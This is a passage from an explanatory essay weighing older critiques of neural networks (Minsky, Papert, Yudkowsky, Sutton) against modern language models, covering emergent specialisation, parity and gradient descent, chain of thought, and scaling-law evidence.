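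The simplest harnesses are the most direct evidence against the designers of the old architectures. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single tool, a command line, and has no planner or long-term memory of the kind Soar has. With Claude Opus 4.5 it fixed 76.8 per cent of the bugs it was tested on, against 77.6 per cent for a much fuller harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* lists another case, in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80 to 100 per cent.

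Models may also be learning to do what harnesses used to do for them. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that further training improved a Qwen model by 0.6 points in the harness made for it and by 22.6 points in an unfamiliar one. This suggests that results differ between harnesses partly because the model is more used to some than others. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) asks why a model that can do sophisticated mathematics should need a simple strategy imposed from outside, and whether it could learn the strategy instead. Early agents depended on their harnesses to make them break a problem into steps and check their work, but reasoning models have already learned to do both.

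Long projects are the best remaining case for structure, since most of these benchmarks use separate tasks that don't require an agent to remember earlier work. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* describes a comparison in which a single agent spent 20 minutes and $9 on a computer game that didn't work. The same model, in a harness that divided the work among several agents, spent six hours and $200 and produced one that did. The extra time and money may explain some of the difference. A team at OpenAI also used agents to write all the code for a product of about a million lines, and found that early progress was slow because the agents lacked the tools and internal structure they needed. People had to supply that structure, as Soar's modellers once did, but the model already had the general knowledge that those modellers had to write down.

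## Does general intelligence need many specially designed parts?

Soar's designers wanted one set of mechanisms for all of thinking, and the connectionists wanted one learning procedure. Some critics argued that both were mistaken because no single principle produces intelligence, and a general mind needs many different parts, each suited to its own job. Large language models seem to be a clear counterexample, since they consist largely of one kind of block repeated many times. But researchers have found specialised parts inside trained networks, which makes the critics' argument harder to dismiss.

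### The case against a single principle

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky described the mind as a large collection of simple agents, none of them intelligent alone. When a child builds a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder calls on others to start the tower, add blocks and decide when to stop. The agent that adds blocks calls on others to find a block, pick it up and put it in place. Builder knows only which agents to call, and the agents that move the hand know nothing about towers. Minsky concluded that the power of intelligence comes from "our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle".

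In his 1990 essay, Minsky argued that a mind with only one kind of representation will do badly at many tasks, because which things count as similar depends on what you want to do with them. Two armchairs of the same shape are equally good to sit in, but if one weighs twice as much, they are very different to somebody who has to carry them upstairs. Any one way of representing chairs makes some comparisons easy and others hard. He thought that even a plain sentence like "Mary gave Jack the book" sets off several representations at once, including a picture of the scene, the feel of handing something over, and ideas about why Mary did it.

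He blamed the search for a single scheme on a wish to imitate physics, which explains a great deal from very few assumptions. He wanted AI to imitate biology instead, because the brain relies on thousands of specialised subsystems that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve.

Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, criticized both Newell, who hoped to express all knowledge as production rules, and the connectionists, who hoped to get everything from networks of neuron-like units. Papert thought that even a mechanism common to all thinking would explain little about any particular kind of thinking. Tigers and sheep both depend on DNA, but the structure of DNA doesn't explain why tigers have stripes. He wanted AI to study how falling in love differs from playing chess, as well as what the two have in common.

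Papert also had a practical argument for keeping parts separate. People divide their activities among rooms and offices because doing everything in one place makes a mess. He expected similar interference in a network that spreads each piece of knowledge over all its connections.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The Blank Slate* (2002), directed the argument at neural networks. He wrote that human thought needs a more sophisticated design than "the uniform tangle of neurons used in generic connectionist networks". He accepted that some neural network can do whatever the mind does, since the brain is one, but denied that a generic network could do all of it with enough training.

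### Physics envy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, gave the most general version of this critique in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002, published in a collection in 2007). He called the search for one simple process behind all of intelligence "physics envy" and thought it was central to AI's past failures. In his view, each project picked a single feature of the mind, such as logic or parallel processing, declared it the key to intelligence, and left out nearly everything else.

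"Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" by Eliezer Yudkowsky compares the parts of a mind to organs. The heart supports everything the body does, including running down prey, by supplying it with oxygen, and a person without one dies. Yudkowsky expected a mind to consist of subsystems that each do an internal job for the others. The paper arranges them in five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

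Yudkowsky also blamed physics envy when AI researchers threw away useful work. Lenat's EURISKO could modify its own heuristics, which might have made it a useful component in other programs. Yudkowsky thought the field had treated it as a failed theory of intelligence, so almost nobody reused the idea, apparently not even Lenat in Cyc.

Researchers did reuse some methods, including neural networks, but only those that work on their own. Yudkowsky granted that you can train a neural network on almost any problem that suits gradual improvement, but he wrote that "genericity is not the same as generality." A method that can learn chess in one run and loan decisions in another does not give you one system that can do both, let alone apply either skill to something new.

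He was careful about how much this proved. He wrote that complexity for its own sake is worse than useless, and that a mind needs the right parts, not just many of them. He also accepted that engineers need not follow the same steps as evolution, because they can plan ahead and introduce several parts at once. He noted that the failure of AI without senses doesn't prove that AI needs senses, since the same reasoning would show that it needs two legs.

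### The step from brains to machines

The argument starts from the human brain, the one general intelligence we know well, which has many specialised parts that work together. Such arrangements don't arise by chance. Yudkowsky imagined an eye that needs five independent genes, each present in a fifth of the population. Only one person in 3,125 would have all five. Natural selection avoids this problem by building in stages, so that each new adaptation relies on older ones that nearly everybody already has. This takes far longer than engineers have, so on this argument they have to work out what the parts are and build them.

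The last step of the argument fails. Natural selection is a simple process, in which organisms vary and some leave more offspring than others, yet it produced eyes and brains without any plan for either. The history that the critics relied on therefore shows that a simple process can produce complicated parts that nobody designed. The question is whether a machine can run such a process with a practical amount of computation.

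Near the end of his essay, Minsky asked why we shouldn't build one huge network that learns to do everything. He admitted that it "could, in principle, be done", because the human brain came out of "one great learning-search". But he dismissed the idea because it would take too much search, since evolution had needed about a billion years and octillions of lives.

Deep learning turned out to need far less computation than evolution, for at least two reasons. Evolution gets very little information from each life, roughly how many offspring the organism left, whereas back-propagation calculates a separate correction for every weight from each batch of examples. Language models also learned from text written by people whose brains evolution had already shaped. This second reason partly supports the critics, because nobody has yet shown that a fairly uniform network can become generally intelligent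 without learning from minds that already are.

Yudkowsky's distinction between genericity and generality was correct about the networks of 2002, which learned one narrow task each. Predicting text is also a single task, but it rewards many abilities, so a generic method produced a general system once the training text covered nearly everything. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, give the example of predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel, where a system may have to eliminate suspects by deduction, work out who had a motive, and judge whether a bullet could have come through the window.

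One of his complaints about physics envy has held up well. He wrote that people who look for a single process expect its discovery to reveal all the secrets of intelligence. Gradient descent can be written in one line, but that line explains very little about how a language model writes a proof or a joke. The critics were right that intelligence has no simple explanation, but wrong to think that somebody needed to explain it before building the machine.

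### Parts that nobody designed

Specialised parts appeared early in deep learning without anyone designing them. AlexNet, which won a 2012 image-recognition contest, was too big for one graphics chip, so its makers split it across two. In every training run, the first layer on one chip came to detect mostly edges and patterns regardless of colour, while the first layer on the other came to detect mostly colour. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), a review, describes the same tendency more generally, in networks whose separate branches specialise without any rule requiring it.

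Faces are a better test, because Yudkowsky had used them as an example. People seem to have a brain region for recognising faces, and he warned AI designers against leaving it out as a human quirk, since the same region might also give people their ability to make very fine visual distinctions. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (2022), Dobs, Martinez-Trujillo and colleagues trained networks to recognise both faces and objects. The networks divided themselves into a part for faces and a part for objects. "We didn't build anything face-ish into our network," the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, told MIT News in *An optimized solution for face recognition*.

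The split depends on the task. According to an abstract of a talk on this work, listed by World Wide, networks split less when their second task was recognising food or cars, for which people don't seem to have special brain regions. So training doesn't create a separate part for every job, and an engineer deciding in advance which jobs needed one could easily have guessed wrong.

Han and colleagues looked for specialisation in language models by testing six models, with between 24 and 123 billion weights, on 46 tasks. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning (including arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. In people, these areas depend on different networks in the brain.

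For each task they wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. To estimate how much each neuron matters to the task, they multiplied the change in its activity between the two problems by how strongly a small change in that neuron pushes the model towards one of the two answers. They then compared the most important 0.1 per cent of neurons across tasks. The overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for two tasks in the same area and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different areas. A program that grouped the tasks using only these overlaps came close to reproducing the four areas.

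Next they took the top neurons for one task, replaced their activity with the activity from the other problem in the pair, and measured how well the model did on other tasks.

| Area that the neurons came from | Drop in accuracy on other tasks in that area | Drop in accuracy in the other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
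| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Damaging the language neurons mostly caused the models to make grammatical mistakes while still reasoning well, whereas damaging the physical-reasoning neurons caused them to write fluent sentences with wrong conclusions.

Physical problems mention objects and social problems mention feelings, so the neurons might respond only to vocabulary. The researchers checked this with GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019 that represents the meanings of such words but can't do the reasoning tasks. They found only a division between language and everything else, which suggests that the finer divisions appear when a model can solve the problems.

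This is good evidence that training produces specialised parts, but they differ from the parts the critics had in mind. Minsky expected clumps of expertise with few connections between them, whereas the specialised neurons in language models sit side by side in the same layers. Even for two tasks in the same area, most of the top neurons are different. Damaging these neurons is also unlike removing a heart, because the rest of the system keeps working. The heart analogy fits the brain badly too. Han and colleagues point out that children who lose a whole hemisphere to epilepsy surgery can grow up with close to normal abilities.

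Han and colleagues suggest that modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems, because brains and language models developed it separately. This claim is less secure, because language models learn from human writing, so the two cases are not as independent as the wings of birds and bats. For many of the 46 tasks, nobody has checked with a brain scanner that people use the network the researchers assumed. The boundaries between areas may also be blurry. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports evidence that language models use shared mechanisms to work out what somebody believes and what a speaker is hinting at, as people seem to do.

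Their explanation for the specialisation is that giving each kind of reasoning its own neurons keeps the signals from interfering and stops learning one kind from overwriting another. The experiment didn't test this hypothesis. It is the same as Papert's argument about rooms and offices, except that the network creates the divisions itself.

Some evidence suggests that the parts of a neural network are less well organized than an engineer would make them. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), searched for the subset of a network's weights that performs a particular function. They found networks often failed to reuse such a subset when the same function was needed elsewhere. These were small networks, and the result may not apply to today's models.

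Engineers can also encourage networks to develop more specialized parts. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) describes a training method in which groups of neurons compete for each picture. Some groups learned to respond to dogs and others to vehicles, and accuracy stayed close to that of an ordinary network. Han and colleagues mention similar work on language models that made them easier to interpret while preserving their reasoning. If a lack of designed modules were holding networks back, adding modules should have clearly improved their performance, but in these cases it mainly made them easier to understand.

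### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew the opposite conclusion from the critics about what designers should do. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that over 70 years of AI, general methods that make use of more computation had beaten methods that build in human knowledge, and by a large margin. He gave four examples:

- In chess, Deep Blue won by massive search, which dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had been trying to use what people understand about the game.
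- In Go, the same thing happened about 20 years later, with the addition that the winning programs learned by playing against themselves.
- In speech recognition, a competition in the 1970s set programs that knew about words, speech sounds and the vocal tract against statistical methods that did much more computation. The statistical methods won, and deep learning later beat them with less built-in knowledge still.
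- In vision, researchers had looked for edges, or for solid shapes built up from cylinders. Deep networks dropped nearly all of this and did much better.

Sutton also explained why researchers keep making the mistake. Built-in knowledge always helps at first, and researchers find it satisfying to add. The available computing power hardly changes during a single project, so adding knowledge seems to be the only way to improve. Over a slightly longer period, computation becomes much cheaper, and the methods that can use it overtake the others.

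Sutton wrote that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex", and critics such as Minsky and Yudkowsky would probably have agreed. Minsky inferred that designers had to assemble this complexity piece by piece. Sutton inferred that they should stop trying, and build only methods that can find it for themselves. Which inference is right depends on whether methods that search and learn are good enough, not on how complex minds are. By 2026, these methods were good enough to produce a system that talks, writes software and proves theorems.

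Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). One of his objections was that the most successful vision networks have human insight built in. A convolutional network applies the same detectors to every part of a picture because its designers knew that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left. Sutton had already acknowledged convolution as one of the few built-in ideas that remained. In 2020, researchers at Google also showed that convolution was less essential than it looked, because a transformer without it could match the best convolutional networks if it trained on enough pictures.

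A better objection is that the essay's examples are all tasks with a clear measure of success and plenty of data or simulated play. There is less evidence for its lesson in tasks that have neither, such as handling unfamiliar objects with a robot hand.

### Do language models follow the lesson?

Sutton doesn't quite agree with the many people who see language models as the best proof of the bitter lesson. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of a knowledge-heavy approach that eventually loses.

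By 2026, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton had settled on calling language models both a positive example, because they got much better with more computation, and a negative one, because the internet is finite and the world is much bigger than what people have written about it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that he left Keen in July 2026 to start Oak Lab, which is trying to build agents that keep learning from experience. He says he has "a vision and inklings" of how to do it, so his alternative is still a plan.

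"Human knowledge" here can mean either what people know or a designer's theory of how the mind divides up its work. A language model's training text is full of the first but doesn't contain the second. The critics wanted designers to supply that theory, but the developers of language models mostly did without one. Even if Sutton is right that text will run out, that doesn't support Minsky's remedy, because Sutton wants even less human design.

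There is a good case that present systems still contain a lot of design. People choose and filter the training text. They train the model first to predict text, then to follow instructions, then to give answers that human raters prefer, and finally to solve problems with checkable answers. They connect it to tools such as search engines and programs that run code. Khurram Javed, Sutton's co-founder, asks who would produce the artificial training data that the large companies now rely on if all their engineers went on holiday. Many models also divide some layers into groups of neurons called experts and send each piece of text to only a few of them.

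An early 2026 essay on Econlib, an economics site, accepts the direction of Sutton's argument but argues that human insight has moved from writing intelligence down to shaping and steering systems that learn it. A reader commented that wanting better learning methods is no objection to the bitter lesson. Sutton would agree, since he told Sequoia Capital that AI does need fancy algorithms, as long as they improve with more computation.

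Most of the design choices on that list set the conditions for learning and don't specify the parts of the mind. This is true even of the experts. Engineers introduced them mainly to save computation, and training decides what each one does. Tools are the exception. A language model that hands a long calculation to a conventional program is the sort of mixed system Minsky recommended, in which a symbolic part makes up for the weaknesses of a network. Tools are useful, but they don't give these models their ability to reason. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad without tools.

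Minsky foresaw part of this in 1990. He predicted that programming would become more like sculpture, because designers would rely on learning to fill in the details. They would have to decide what a system should learn, how many examples it needed, what should count as success and when to stop. That fairly describes work at an AI company today. But he also expected designers to lay out the parts. He guessed that a design for learning to recognise particular people might need dozens of different organs, layers and pathways, but Dobs and colleagues' networks learned to recognise faces without such a plan.

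## Were Minsky and Papert right that neural networks would not scale?

Minsky doubted that one huge network could learn everything, based on a mathematical argument as well as evidence from biology. He and Papert developed the argument in *Perceptrons* (1969), which they reissued with a new epilogue in 1988, when neural networks were popular again. The book's theorems concern machines with one layer of adjustable weights, and its main results are correct. In the epilogue, Minsky and Papert predicted that deeper networks trained by gradient descent would do well on small problems and break down on large ones. Today's networks are more than a million times larger than those of 1988, so we can check this prediction.

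### What the 1969 book proved

A perceptron in the book decides whether a figure drawn on a grid of points has some property. Each of its fixed detectors examines some of the points and outputs 0 or 1. The perceptron answers yes if the weighted sum of these outputs is above a threshold. Training changes only the weights. Minsky and Papert asked what such a machine cannot do if each detector covers only a small part of the figure.

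A perceptron cannot, for example, tell whether a figure is all in one piece. Suppose three long horizontal lines lie one above another, and a short stroke at each end joins the middle line to either the top or the bottom line. If both strokes go up, the bottom line is separate, and if both go down, the top line is separate. If one goes up and the other goes down, all three lines are connected.

Suppose no detector is wide enough to cover both ends. With both strokes up, the figure is in two pieces, so the total must be below the threshold. Flipping only the left stroke connects the figure, so the total must rise above the threshold, and only detectors near the left end can cause the rise. Likewise, flipping only the right stroke must push the total above the threshold through detectors near the right end. If we flip both strokes, the total rises by both amounts, so whatever the weights, the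 machine classifies the figure as connected even though it is in two pieces.

Liu covers the stronger versions of this result, which limit how many points a detector may depend on rather than how wide it may be. The number needed to decide connectedness grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of points on the grid. The only topological property a machine with a fixed limit can learn is a figure's number of pieces minus its number of holes. It can't tell a solid blob from a ring with a separate dot beside it, because the difference is one for both. A small program that moves around the figure and remembers only two locations can easily decide connectedness. Minsky and Papert concluded that some tasks are inherently serial, meaning that their steps must be done one after another.

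Their other main example was parity, the task of telling whether an odd number of inputs are on. With two inputs it is XOR. Using detectors that switch on only when every input in some group is on, the total for two inputs can be

x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

and for three inputs

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + 4x₁x₂x₃

Each formula gives 1 for an odd number of active inputs and 0 for an even number. The largest weight doubles with every extra input, so with 100 inputs it is 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹. Any machine of this kind that separates odd from even by a clear margin needs weights at least that large. If the weights start at zero, the learning rule needs at least 2ⁿ/n corrections for n inputs, which is over 52,000 for 20 inputs and about 10²⁸ for 100. Minsky and Papert remarked that such weights take more memory than a list of all the figures, which "strains the idea that the machine is making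 some kind of abstraction".

Minsky and Papert proved much less about networks with more layers. If the only restriction on the units is that they form no loops, a deep network can compute any function of its inputs, so there are no general limits to prove. According to Liu, that was their real objection to deep networks. They judged that the extension to many layers would be sterile because they lacked a theory of what deep networks cannot do and suspected that a rule making small local improvements would get stuck in poor solutions.

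### The forecasts of 1988

Back-propagation had answered the practical question of how to train hidden units by the time the new edition came out. Minsky and Papert were not impressed. The epilogue pointed out that back-propagation is an efficient way of calculating a gradient and doesn't remove the limits of gradient descent, which is true. It also pointed out that the celebrated demonstrations were tiny, and that methods often work on toy problems and fail on bigger ones, which was also fair. It then made a set of predictions about what would happen as networks grew:

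- Gradient descent would fail on large problems unless they were of low order, which means that small groups of inputs already give some evidence about the answer.
- The weights would have to grow exponentially.
- Training would get trapped in local minima, which are settings of the weights that no small change improves, even though much better settings exist elsewhere.
- Nobody can train on every possible input, so training has to use samples, and the random error in the samples would drown the signal.
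- Builders would therefore have to replace a large uniform network with many small ones, each suited to its own job.

### Parity, worked through

The prediction about low-order problems is based on parity. If a network begins by guessing ½ for every pair of inputs, which is the best guess without any information, each weight then moves in proportion to the difference between the target and the guess, multiplied by that weight's input.

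| Inputs | Right answer | Shortfall | Push on first weight | Push on second weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | −½ | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | +½ | 0 | +½ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | +½ | +½ | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | −½ | −½ | −½ |
| Total | | | 0 | 0 |

In XOR, knowing one input bit doesn't help predict the answer, because the answer is 1 half of the time whether that bit is on or off. The training examples therefore push each weight equally in both directions, and neither weight moves.

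The parity of three bits is 1 for 001, 010, 100 and 111, and 0 for the other four strings. If we know that the first bit is on, the possible strings are 100, 101, 110 and 111, and two of the four have parity 1. If we know that the first two bits are on, only 110 and 111 remain, with parities 0 and 1. So knowing one or two of the bits gives no evidence about the parity. The same holds for strings of any length, because if even one bit is unknown, flipping it flips the parity, so half of the possible strings have parity 1 and half have parity 0.

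Hidden units don't overcome this unless they are connected to every bit that counts. A hidden unit connected to only the first two of three bits gives the same output for 110 as for 111. The shortfalls for those strings are −½ and +½, so they cancel, and gradient descent leaves the weight on the unit's output unchanged. If a unit switches on only for 111, just one string in eight pushes that weight, so the average push is 1/16. For a unit that switches on for only one 30-bit string, the average push is about one two-billionth.

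Some other units get a larger gradient when every bit counts, such as one that switches on when more than half of the bits are on. In the hardest version of the parity task, only some of the bits count and the network isn't told which. With n bits, there are 2ⁿ possible selections. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah proved that, at any setting of the weights, the gradient is almost the same whichever selection is correct. Its variance across selections shrinks in proportion to 1/2ⁿ. In their experiments, networks learned the task for short strings but made no progress at around 30 bits.

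In 1988, Gerald Tesauro and Bob Janssens trained networks by back-propagation on the parity of two to eight bits and found that training time grew roughly as 4ⁿ, where n is the number of input bits. Adding two bits therefore made training take about 16 times as long.

Later work made the limit more exact. Boaz Barak and colleagues (2022) studied sparse parity, a task in which only a few of the input bits matter. If three of 50 bits matter, there are 19,600 possible sets of three. Ordinary networks learned such tasks in a number of steps comparable to the number needed to search through the possible sets. Their error stayed flat for a long time and then fell suddenly, although the weights had been moving gradually towards the right bits throughout.

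Minsky and Papert were right about parity, but it is hard for gradient descent, not for learning in general. If the examples contain no errors, solving linear equations modulo 2 can identify the relevant bits from slightly more than n examples, where n is the number of input bits.

### Computing it one step at a time

People work out whether a long string has an odd number of ones by going through it digit by digit and keeping track, rather than by looking at it all at once. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1, the running answer (1 for odd, 0 for even) is 1 after the first digit, stays at 1 after the 0, becomes 0 after the next 1, and returns to 1 after the last.

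Each step needs only two bits, the running answer and the next bit. If the network has to write down every running answer, and training corrects each one, the 30-bit problem becomes 29 copies of the two-bit problem. A unit that detects two ones gets an average push of 1/8 at each step, however long the string is, and a single training example contains many steps. Writing out intermediate results like this is called chain of thought.

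Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved a version of this for a one-layer transformer in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024). If training used only final answers, any method based on gradients of limited precision needed a very large number of steps to learn parity. If training also included the intermediate parities, with the correct ones supplied at each stage, the transformer could learn the task in a single update. It could also learn efficiently when it had to generate the whole chain itself, if extra training data let it check its intermediate steps.

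Multiplication is similar, since a middle digit of a long product depends on many digits of both numbers. Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber (2024) trained the smallest version of GPT-2 to multiply. Trained only on final answers, it could not get beyond four-digit numbers. They then trained it with the working written out and removed the steps a few at a time, until it multiplied nine-digit numbers with up to 99 per cent accuracy and no written working. The network could represent the solution from the start, but gradient descent could not find it without the steps.

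Language models first learned to produce intermediate answers from text in which people had shown their working, and then from training that rewarded chains of steps leading to correct answers. A model that writes a line and then reads it back is doing serial computation, which partly supports the 1969 book's claim that connectedness and similar tasks need it. The book also noted that layered machines with loops raise different questions from those without, and a model that rereads its own output is part of such a loop. Minsky and Papert did not foresee that the same uniform network could learn to run the loop.

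### Local minima

Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error, like walking downhill on a landscape where height is the error and position is the weights. It can therefore stop at the bottom of a small valley while a much deeper one lies elsewhere. This is a serious worry when there are one or two weights.

Local minima are much less of a problem in networks with many weights, because a point is a local minimum only if the error rises in every direction. If each direction at a flat point were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, then with 20 weights only about one flat point in a million would be a minimum. The others would be saddle points, where the error still falls in some direction. Directions in a real network aren't independent, so this is only an intuition. But a year after Minsky and Papert's epilogue, Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik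 proved that in networks whose units simply output the weighted sum of their inputs, every flat point that isn't a best solution is a saddle point.

For ordinary networks, the first evidence came from experiments. Anna Choromanska and colleagues (2015) trained many networks of different sizes, from different random starting weights, to recognise handwritten digits. Small networks sometimes ended up with poor solutions. Larger networks reached better and more similar results, so it hardly mattered which local minimum a network ended in. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues (2017) then trained networks on 50,000 pictures with randomly assigned labels, and the networks learned the labels perfectly even though there was no pattern to find. Within a couple of years, several groups had proved that gradient descent brings the training error to zero if a network has enough units for its number of training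 examples.

In 1996, Peter Auer, Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth showed that even a single neuron can have exponentially many bad local minima on some datasets. Minsky and Papert had reason to worry about them when networks had a few dozen units, but they were wrong to expect more trouble as networks grew. A network with far more weights than it needs has many good solutions, and almost any starting point is near one.

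Parity doesn't support this prediction. A large network can memorise the parities of its training strings and still do no better than guessing on new ones. Gradient descent has not got trapped in that case, since it has fitted the training data perfectly. It missed the rule because nothing in the examples led it there.

### Exponential weights

Minsky and Papert found some evidence in the connectionists' own work that weights grow with the size of the problem. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had trained a network with two hidden units to tell whether a row of six inputs was symmetrical. The weights from the three inputs on each side settled into the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, which gives each possible pattern on one side its own total. A network that used the same pattern of weights with 200 inputs would need some weights 2⁹⁹ times as large as others.

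The plan is necessary only if the network has so few hidden units. Suppose that each mirrored pair of inputs has two hidden units of its own. One switches on if only the left input is on, and the other if only the right input is on. The output unit gives 1 unless a hidden unit is on. For 200 inputs this takes 200 hidden units, and every weight can be 1 or −1. Parity has a similar solution, with one hidden unit that switches on if at least one input is on, another for at least two, and so on. Output weights that alternate between 1 and −1 give the right answer.

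So the huge weights resulted from using few units or restricted detectors, and later networks grew by adding units. Engineers now commonly round each weight in a language model to four bits, which allows only 16 different values within a group of weights, and the model loses little accuracy. That would not be possible if language models depended on weights that differed by enormous factors.

### Sampling noise

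Training usually estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent. The estimate's random error shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so halving the error takes four times as many examples. Whether this error matters depends on how large the true gradient is.

Minsky and Papert were right to fear that neural networks would not scale on parity problems where the relevant bits are unknown. With n bits, the gradient differences that would identify the relevant ones are about 1/2ⁿᐟ² in size, so a batch needs roughly 2ⁿ examples to detect them. At 30 bits, one useful step takes about a billion examples.

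Most tasks have much stronger signals. In English text, a few dozen examples are enough to show that "u" usually follows "q". In 2018, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI measured the noise to predict the largest batch worth using. They found it was tens of thousands of examples for sorting photographs and millions for training a system to play the video game Dota 2. Noise generally matters more as training goes on, because the easy patterns run out and the remaining ones are fainter. Developers respond with larger batches and smaller steps, which require more computation but keep training practical.

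### What happened when networks grew

The predictions about minima, weights and noise all gave reason to expect that bigger networks would stop improving. From about 2017, researchers tested this systematically. A group at Baidu found that error fell smoothly as training data grew, in translation, speech recognition, image recognition and language modelling. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues trained language models of similar design and many sizes. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, followed simple power laws. Across many orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in computation cut the loss by about 11 per cent.

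These scaling laws were not perfect. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that the models of the time were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Their 70-billion-weight model, Chinchilla, outperformed a model four times its size that had used about the same computation, because Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much text. This changed the advice on how to scale, but increasing size and data together kept improving performance.

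For years, companies did not publish the loss of their best models, and many people suspected that the gains were running out. OpenAI's chief scientist ended the silence with *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that modern AI mostly harnesses the intelligence that comes from the simple process of training a predictor on a very large body of data. He proposes tracking progress through perplexity, whose logarithm is the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as somebody choosing between two equally likely options.

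overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the models' average uncertainty about the next piece of code fell from the equivalent of about 2.7 equally likely options to about 2.1.

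Working for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the data as confirming that pretraining still brings gains. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with his company's curve, which also falls. He adds that the loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but does not measure the reinforcement learning that follows.

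The new data are strong evidence against a general breakdown, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from size. Under a power law, steady growth in computation should make the loss fall more and more slowly, but the loss has fallen faster and faster. Better data, better training methods or a sudden jump in computation must explain the difference. The experiments of 2020 tested Minsky and Papert's claim more directly, by varying size while keeping the design much the same, and the results contradicted it.

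The prediction that large networks would have to be replaced by collections of small ones has not held up either. Language models grew by repeating one kind of block, and their specialised parts formed during training. Chain of thought comes closest to fulfilling the prediction because it splits a hard problem into small ones, but the same network does every step in sequence.

### Why a correct theorem supported a wrong forecast

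Minsky and Papert had said that gradient descent would work on low-order problems, so their forecast depended on how many useful problems are of low order. They treated parity and connectedness as typical of the problems a general intelligence would face. Parity is an extreme case because changing any one input always changes the answer, whereas changing one pixel in a photograph of a cat almost never matters. A reader who misses a word in a sentence can usually still follow it, and someone who knows only the last two words can make a fair guess at the next. Tasks like these provide plenty of partial evidence, which gradient descent can use.

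Partial evidence can also help a network learn patterns that give no evidence by themselves. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues (2021, 2022) studied this with functions they called staircases. Suppose a score is the sum of the first bit, the parity of the first two bits, and the parity of the first three. The first bit is easy to learn because the score is higher on average when it is on. Once a network has a unit for the first bit, the second bit becomes informative, because it raises the score when the first bit is off and lowers it when the first bit is on. The third bit then becomes informative in the same way. If the score were only the three-bit parity, no single bit would be informative at the start. Abbe and colleagues showed that for an important class of networks, having such steps is nearly necessary and sufficient for learning quickly.

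Parity itself is easier to learn from uneven data, and real data are never uniform. The proof that no group of bits gives any evidence assumes that every string is equally likely. If each of two bits is on three quarters of the time, the answer is 1 in a quarter of the cases where the first bit is on, and in three quarters of the cases where it is off. The first bit is then a large clue, though the gap between the two cases halves with each extra bit that counts. Amit Daniely and Eran Malach (2020) proved that a network with one hidden layer can learn some parities from uneven data of this sort that it can't learn from uniform data.

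Connectedness turned out to be hard but learnable. The Path-X benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a path joins two marked dots in a picture of tangled curves, which the model must read as a single sequence of 16,384 pixels. For some time no model did better than guessing, but in 2021 S4, a new kind of network designed for long sequences, got 88 per cent right. The result also illustrates that the choice of architecture matters when a task depends on widely separated inputs.

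Some useful tasks are like parity. Cryptographers design ciphers so that partial solutions reveal nothing, and neural networks don't learn to break good ciphers from examples of their output. Minsky and Papert's forecast would have been right if they had limited it to such tasks.

### Did the book kill neural networks?

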